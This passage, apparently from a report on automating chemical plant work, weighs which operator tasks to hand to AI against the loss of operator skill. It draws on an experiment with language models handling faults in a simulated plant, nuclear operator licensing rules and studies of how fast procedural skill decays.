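Start-up may also be easier to automate than its score of 1 suggests. Yokogawa's *Implementation of Modular Procedural Automation* describes a gas plant in Abu Dhabi that began automating start-up and shutdown in 2019. Engineers turned the methods of the plant's most skilled operators into a fixed sequence. To heat an incinerator, for example, the software raises the temperature by 25°C an hour and starts the next step only when the incinerator is hot enough. Yokogawa sells the software and says it saves working hours, but gives no figure. In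 Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, a Siemens executive also names this kind of automation, which covers start-up, as a good early candidate.

Engineers wrote these scripts, so they don't show that an AI could work out a start-up for itself. But if the company gave start-up an ease score of 5, then under the easiest-first order it would hand the AI start-up instead of alarm sorting. That would leave 63 hours of practice instead of 49, but none of it at start-up.

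An experiment from November 2026 offers a rough test of two of the other ease scores. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) had small language models handle 20 sets of faults in a simulated chemical plant. When neither AI nor an operator responded, the plant stopped in 18 of them. With the three better models and some check on their actions, it stopped in five to eight.

The models were good at finding faults and at simple responses. GPT-5 nano ranked a real fault as the top suspect in 15 of the 20 cases, and the larger GPT-5 mini did so in 18. When a single pump failed, the AI could usually save the plant by starting the spare. These results roughly fit the score of 4 for alarm sorting, although a simple program with fixed rules ranked a real fault first in 14 cases.

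Leaks were much harder to handle. In one run, GPT-5 nano lowered the target level of a leaking drum, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at about minute 23 of the simulation, compared with minute 46 when nobody intervened. Most runs with this leak ended in a stop, which fits a low score for leak isolation, although the AI was managing the process from the control room rather than closing a valve beside the leak.

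The models also did badly when the plant lost cooling, but Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have worked, so a person limited to one action would probably have failed too. The researchers ran each combination once and paused the simulated plant while the AI generated its answer. Today's best models would probably do better, but in a real plant the leak would continue until they responded.

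### Why hours are a crude measure of skill

The example wrongly treats an hour of logging as equal to an hour of start-up. The rules for American nuclear operators count both time and tasks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, operators at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep a licence active. If they fall short, they need 40 hours of supervised work before they can resume.

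The rules also require operators to practise certain tasks, on the plant or a simulator: start-up, shutdown, loss of coolant and loss of electrical power every year, and certain failures of automatic controls every two years. The operators in the danger-first plant could easily work enough hours and still not meet this requirement, because none of their 116 hours involves a start-up.

Skill also doesn't fade in proportion to the hours of practice lost. In Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), the engineer Dave Strobhar describes a Lamar University study commissioned by Strobhar's research group. Engineering students trained for about three weeks to run a simulated distillation column, then let advanced process control run it for different lengths of time. After one week they had lost about 10% of their skill. After two weeks their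 accuracy had halved, from about 60% to 30%, and longer periods of automation didn't reduce it further.

If plant operators follow the same pattern, the time between their sessions at the controls is what matters, and you can't tell that from a weekly total. Strobhar expects experienced operators to lose skill in a similar pattern but by different amounts. Some plants switch the automation off for a week at a time so that operators can practice, which Strobhar considers expensive. Switching it off for an hour per shift might work better, but Strobhar had no data on that.

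Other research suggests a slower decline. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement, found that people who stopped using a skill had lost half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. The Lamar students may have forgotten faster because they had only just learned the task.

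Even the slower rate is a problem for start-ups. Six hours a week adds up to about 300 hours a year, but the unit may start up only once a year, so those hours could all fall within a few weeks. Operators would then lose more than half their gain in accuracy before the next start-up, even though the company never gave the task to AI.

Hours do have one advantage over years of service, because they measure what people are doing now. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience did, and long-haul pilots, who make fewer flights, did worse. A company could therefore record when each operator last did each task by hand. In the danger-first plant, that record would show straight away that operators lacked start-up practice.
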